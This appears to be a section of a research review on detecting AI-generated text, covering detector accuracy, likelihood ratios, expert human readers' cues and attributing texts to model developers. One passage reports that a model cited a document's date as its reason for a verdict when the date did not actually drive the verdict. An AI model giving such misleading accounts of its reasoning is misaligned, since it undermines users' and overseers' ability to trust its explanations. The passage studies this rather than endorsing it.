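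The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models continued the raw opening while the chat models were instructed to write about the topic and begin with the given words. Anand and colleagues added this instruction because a chat model given raw text tends to produce phrases like "Sure! Here is", which would have made detection too easy. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. But the gap of about 89 percentage points is probably too large for these differences to explain.

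A second measurement supports the same conclusion. For each word in a continuation, the researchers found the longest passage starting there that also appears in a large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. In news articles, these matches averaged 11.7 words for the human originals, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for chat models. The human figure is probably inflated because the collection may contain some of the original articles. The gap between base and chat models is more informative, and suggests that training a model as an assistant moves its phrasing away from what people write.

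### Detectors in late 2026

Detection of ordinary chatbot prose has become very accurate. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised detectors with general-purpose models given one text and a simple prompt. Across 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, but the result for Gemini doesn't depend on Pangram's product.

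With these rates, a flag from Gemini has a likelihood ratio of about 9,400, compared with 68 for a loop in the main example. It would raise a 1% probability of machine authorship to about 99%. A "human" verdict would lower the same 1% to about 0.03%, so it is also informative, unlike the absence of a loop.

A likelihood ratio that large depends on a single error, so its exact size means little. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram also made one error, flagging one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Pangram did much worse at catching human abstracts that a model had rewritten. It labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of these as fully human, depending on the field, and the share also varied strongly with the version of the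 model. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 0.11% of human abstracts and missed 45.2% of rewritten ones, a flag would raise a 1% probability of machine authorship to 83%.

Smaller tests are consistent with this but can't confirm it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Companies' own figures need more care. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several, including Pangram's claimed 99.98% accuracy on machine text. Such a figure can be accurate for fully generated text but misleading about how well the detector handles rewritten text.

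The correct label for a text with a human opening and a machine continuation is "mixed", but this label is less trustworthy than "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these essays "AI", but Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were also counted. GPTZero's rose tenfold when both "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts were included.

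General-purpose models have only recently become good at identifying who wrote a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The cues they cite for machine prose include habits of style, such as hedged claims, rather than failures of continuation. Another such habit, an openly stated moral, leads them to suspect that a machine supplied the ideas too.

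The reasons a model gives for a verdict aren't always what determined it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the first language models as proof that a human wrote the text. When the researchers changed every year in 190 such documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice.

### Experienced readers

Some people can do nearly as well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles in English, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. Four readers who rarely used language models for writing performed close to chance on the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, but felt confident. The majority vote of five readers who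 often used the models for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

Individually, the experts caught between 59% and 97% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human ones. The weakest expert had done well on the older models but caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles, and none of those revised to sound more human. This expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. With so few articles, the study can only establish that the vote's likelihood ratio is at least about 50, though it may be much higher.

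The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while models switch to alternatives such as "notes". Less experienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as suspicious and expected people to write more correctly than machines, although Russell and colleagues point out that people make more grammatical mistakes.

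These cues are very different from those that worked on GPT-2. In the game where players looked for the join, errors of common sense were the most reliable clue and generic language was a poor one. Three years later, predictable structure had become one of the best clues, and loops were not among the main ones. A guide to spotting machine text can therefore go out of date within a few years. Each article in this study was written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, so the experts never had to judge a machine continuation of human text. A human opening might hide some of the formulas they looked for.

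### Naming the model from its artefacts

If a text contains a loop, the repeated phrase can reveal which family of models wrote it. Three formatting phrases, the most common being an empty code block, accounted for 59.5% of the phrases that GPT-OSS repeated in Kwon and Zou's experiment. They appeared in 0.1% of Qwen's outputs and in none from DeepSeek or Llama. Chinese text is another clue, occurring in 9.0% of Qwen's loops and 1.5% of DeepSeek's. Since Qwen also looped more often, about 0.93% of all its texts contained a loop with Chinese in it, compared with 0.03% of DeepSeek's. This ratio of about 30 to 1 applies only to texts written without a chat template, and only if those two families are the candidates.

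Texts without loops also carry information about their source. Kwon and Zou removed the loops, converted the remaining text into numbers that represent its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on the result. It identified the correct model family 80.4% of the time and the correct model, out of sixteen, 49.6% of the time. Most errors were between versions of a model that differ only in size. The classifier probably relied largely on subject matter, since each family tended to produce particular topics when the opening didn't set one. Subject matter would be much less useful as evidence when a prefix sets the topic.

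People find it very hard to identify the source of a text. Wang and colleagues showed readers only five examples from four possible sources, then asked them to identify the source of new texts. The readers were right 21% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. They had noticed some real artefacts, including repetition in text from Cohere's model and rows of "YES" or "NO" at the end of texts from another model, BLOOMz, but such artefacts help only with the texts that contain them.

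Current models can often name the company behind a text that has no obvious faults. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from eleven developers. Claude Opus 5.5, given no list of candidates, named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight developers, the best result by any model was 35%. The models cited small habits, such as GPT's missing comma before the last item in a list, Gemini's mixture of straight and curly quotation marks, and the spaces Claude puts around its dashes. Routine copy-editing or a word processor's automatic formatting could remove any of these by accident.

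Detectors often named the wrong developer when one developer's models wrote like another's. Three of the detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. This fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, though a detector may also name a familiar model when it doesn't recognise a style. Identifying the exact model was harder than identifying the developer. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.
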